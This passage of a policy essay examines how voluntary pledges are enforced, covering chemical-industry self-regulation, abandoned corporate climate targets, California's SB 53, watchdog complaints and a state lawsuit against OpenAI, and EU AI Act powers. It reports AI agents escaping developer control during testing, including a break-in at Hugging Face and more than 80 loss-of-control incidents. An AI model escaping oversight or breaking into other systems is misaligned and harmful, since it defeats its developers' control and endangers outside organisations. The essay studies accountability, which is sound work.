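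By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then also required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme.

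Certification still lets a company choose an easy target, as the White House accord's audits do. The pollution studies can't show whether certification helped, because their data end before certification began.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Responsible Care never required its members to set numerical targets. Many companies have since set them for their greenhouse gas emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets for 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (30.7%) never disclosed the outcome.

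Finland's national airline, Finnair, was one of the companies whose climate targets disappeared. By 2020 its financial statements no longer mentioned the old goal, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Based on disclosed outcomes alone, 12% of firms failed. Jiang and colleagues used firms' own data to work out the results for dropped targets that set an absolute level of emissions, and found that 63% would have been missed. If the same share held for all dropped targets, about 28% of firms failed. Some firms had replaced a dropped target with a more ambitious one, so dropping a target is not always a way to hide a failure.

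Firms that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings didn't fall significantly either, except at one agency for firms that had missed unambitious targets. Yet firms' ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets, so a firm could benefit from making a promise that it later quietly abandoned.

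News organisations reported on only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Of the 78 firms that missed their targets and whose reports the researchers found, 52 did not acknowledge the failure, and news organisations reported none of those failures. Around the time of the articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz, the companies' shares fell by roughly 4% to 6% relative to what the market's movements would predict, and both companies later faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases can't prove that the articles caused the share price falls or the proposals.

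### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, also makes AI companies' own safety frameworks binding. It applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from models used internally.

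When they release a new model, these companies must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they made under the framework. They may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A company that breaks these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions to meet opponents' concerns.

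A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy the deterrence condition, although the publicity of a lawsuit might add substantially to the penalty. The chance of detection is also low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

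*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law more favourably, as a first step that generates evidence about AI risks while governments still know too little to write detailed rules. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The need for evidence is a fair reason to start with disclosure, but a weaker one if nobody acts on what companies disclose or notices what they leave out.

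### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public attempt to hold a company to its framework under SB 53. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

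OpenAI replied that its own wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. But it also said it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the original text was clear.

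OpenAI published its explanation at the same time as the release it excused. If the company knew the framework's text was unclear, it could have amended it beforehand. The explanation should therefore carry weight for later models but little for this one. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the law's requirements. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6,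 the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document describes how its practices align with specific regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

The missing tiers alone don't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details" of its assessments. That wording doesn't clearly commit it to publishing a tier for each risk, though a reader could reasonably expect one. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

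The missing assessment is a more serious charge. OpenAI's document says it currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to enough deaths, injuries or damage, and it requires a public summary of such assessments with each release. OpenAI therefore either made the assessment and should have published a summary, or did not make it and departed from its framework. The company could answer the charge by pointing to the pages of its safety reports that contain the summary, but its general statement of confidence did not do that.

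### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tests its models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

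If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, this company and others could be liable for general assurances about safety as well as for what they wrote in formal frameworks.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, or about $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, based on the number of brochures and other messages the company had sent out. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

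Court orders could achieve more than the money. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would be harder to abandon than a voluntary promise of better safeguards, because a judge can punish a company that ignores it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins during tests. Those disclosures are relevant to whether California is treating companies equally, but not to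 whether OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The incident also exposed a gap in SB 53. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the law's definitions require an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so a break-in that injures nobody may not count. OpenAI has itself called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

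### Duties and powers under the EU AI Act

European law relies less on what a company chooses to promise. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

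A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and companies that sign it write a safety framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both this code and California's requirements. The European Commission has to determine whether a company met the Act's own requirements, so a company that departs from its framework isn't automatically liable. For the same reason, a company can't escape those requirements by writing a weaker framework.

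Under the Act's timetable, the duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, access to the model. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and it can order the company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

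| | SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company has to live up to | Its own framework, plus duties to report and disclose | What it told the public, and other laws | Duties set by the Act |
| Who enforces it against AI developers | Attorney general | Attorney general, in the current suit | European Commission |
| How the enforcer gets evidence | Reports from companies and staff, and investigations | Subpoenas and court proceedings | Demands for documents and access to models |
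| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. To impose the same amount under SB 53, California would have to prove 600 violations, each severe enough for the top penalty.

The Act also includes some of the steps above. Before it fines a company, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. It can also open a structured dialogue before ordering a remedy, and if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This seems a good way to use a pledge, because the company designs the remedy and can't later withdraw it on its own. To use these powers well, the Commission still needs staff who can tell whether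 a model's evaluation was any good.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that could be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. SB 53 may encourage this because it binds companies to whatever they publish without setting a standard for the content. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law has companies adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

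The emissions study gives the worry some support. In countries where companies had to publish environmental information, firms dropped 34% of their targets without disclosing the outcome, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it.

Investors may also give executives a reason to keep pledges vague, even if no regulator is watching. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when companies announced emissions targets, and fell further when the announcement was more credible. The companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors therefore seem to recognise a serious promise and expect it to cost money.

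But scrutiny doesn't always lead to silence. Firms in countries with a freer press missed and dropped fewer targets, and firms whose emissions got more media coverage also dropped fewer. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that companies with higher emissions were more likely to make formal climate commitments, probably because they face more pressure, though some in exposed industries stayed vague. These are only correlations, but they suggest that companies drop promises mainly where people are unlikely to notice.

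A legal minimum answers the objection most directly, because it applies whatever a company promises. If health inspectors require every camp kitchen to label allergens, a camp director gains little by deleting "nut-free" from the website. Legislators may not know enough to set a danger threshold for AI, and a bad one could be hard to remove. They could still require every framework to name its thresholds, the test for each, the person who decides and the date by which the company will publish the result. Companies would still choose what to promise, but they would have to make their promises specific enough to check.

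Companies can attract punishment by being honest about their breaches. California's case against OpenAI draws on the company's own count of incidents and its published research, so other companies may conclude that they should count incidents less carefully. A regulator can help offset this by imposing a much smaller penalty for a breach that a company reports before anyone else does.

The discount for owning up has to be large. With the earlier numbers, parents who test one week in five have a 10% chance of catching the sauce, so a director who stays silent faces an expected loss of $200, a tenth of the $2,000 penalty. Owning up has to cost less than that, but if it costs nothing, a director could use the sauce all summer and confess in September. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it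 promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that plants which reported their own violations went on to have better environmental records, so such reports can be a sign that a company is policing itself properly.

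Public notice of changes makes specific promises less risky for a company, because it can openly change one that turns out to be a mistake. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days. That still allows it to loosen a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public almost a month later. Notice should come before the change takes effect, except when a company is tightening a rule. The old version of a safety framework should also continue to apply to any model already in testing. Otherwise, a company could revise the framework just as the framework was about to stop a launch.

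Some companies will still cut their promises back to whatever the law requires. Customers, investors and rating agencies can make more ambitious promises worth keeping by withholding most of the reward until companies fulfill them. Firms with climate targets got most of their credit when they announced the targets. A rating agency could instead give an AI company a few points for making a specific pledge and the rest once an outside checker confirms that the company has kept it.
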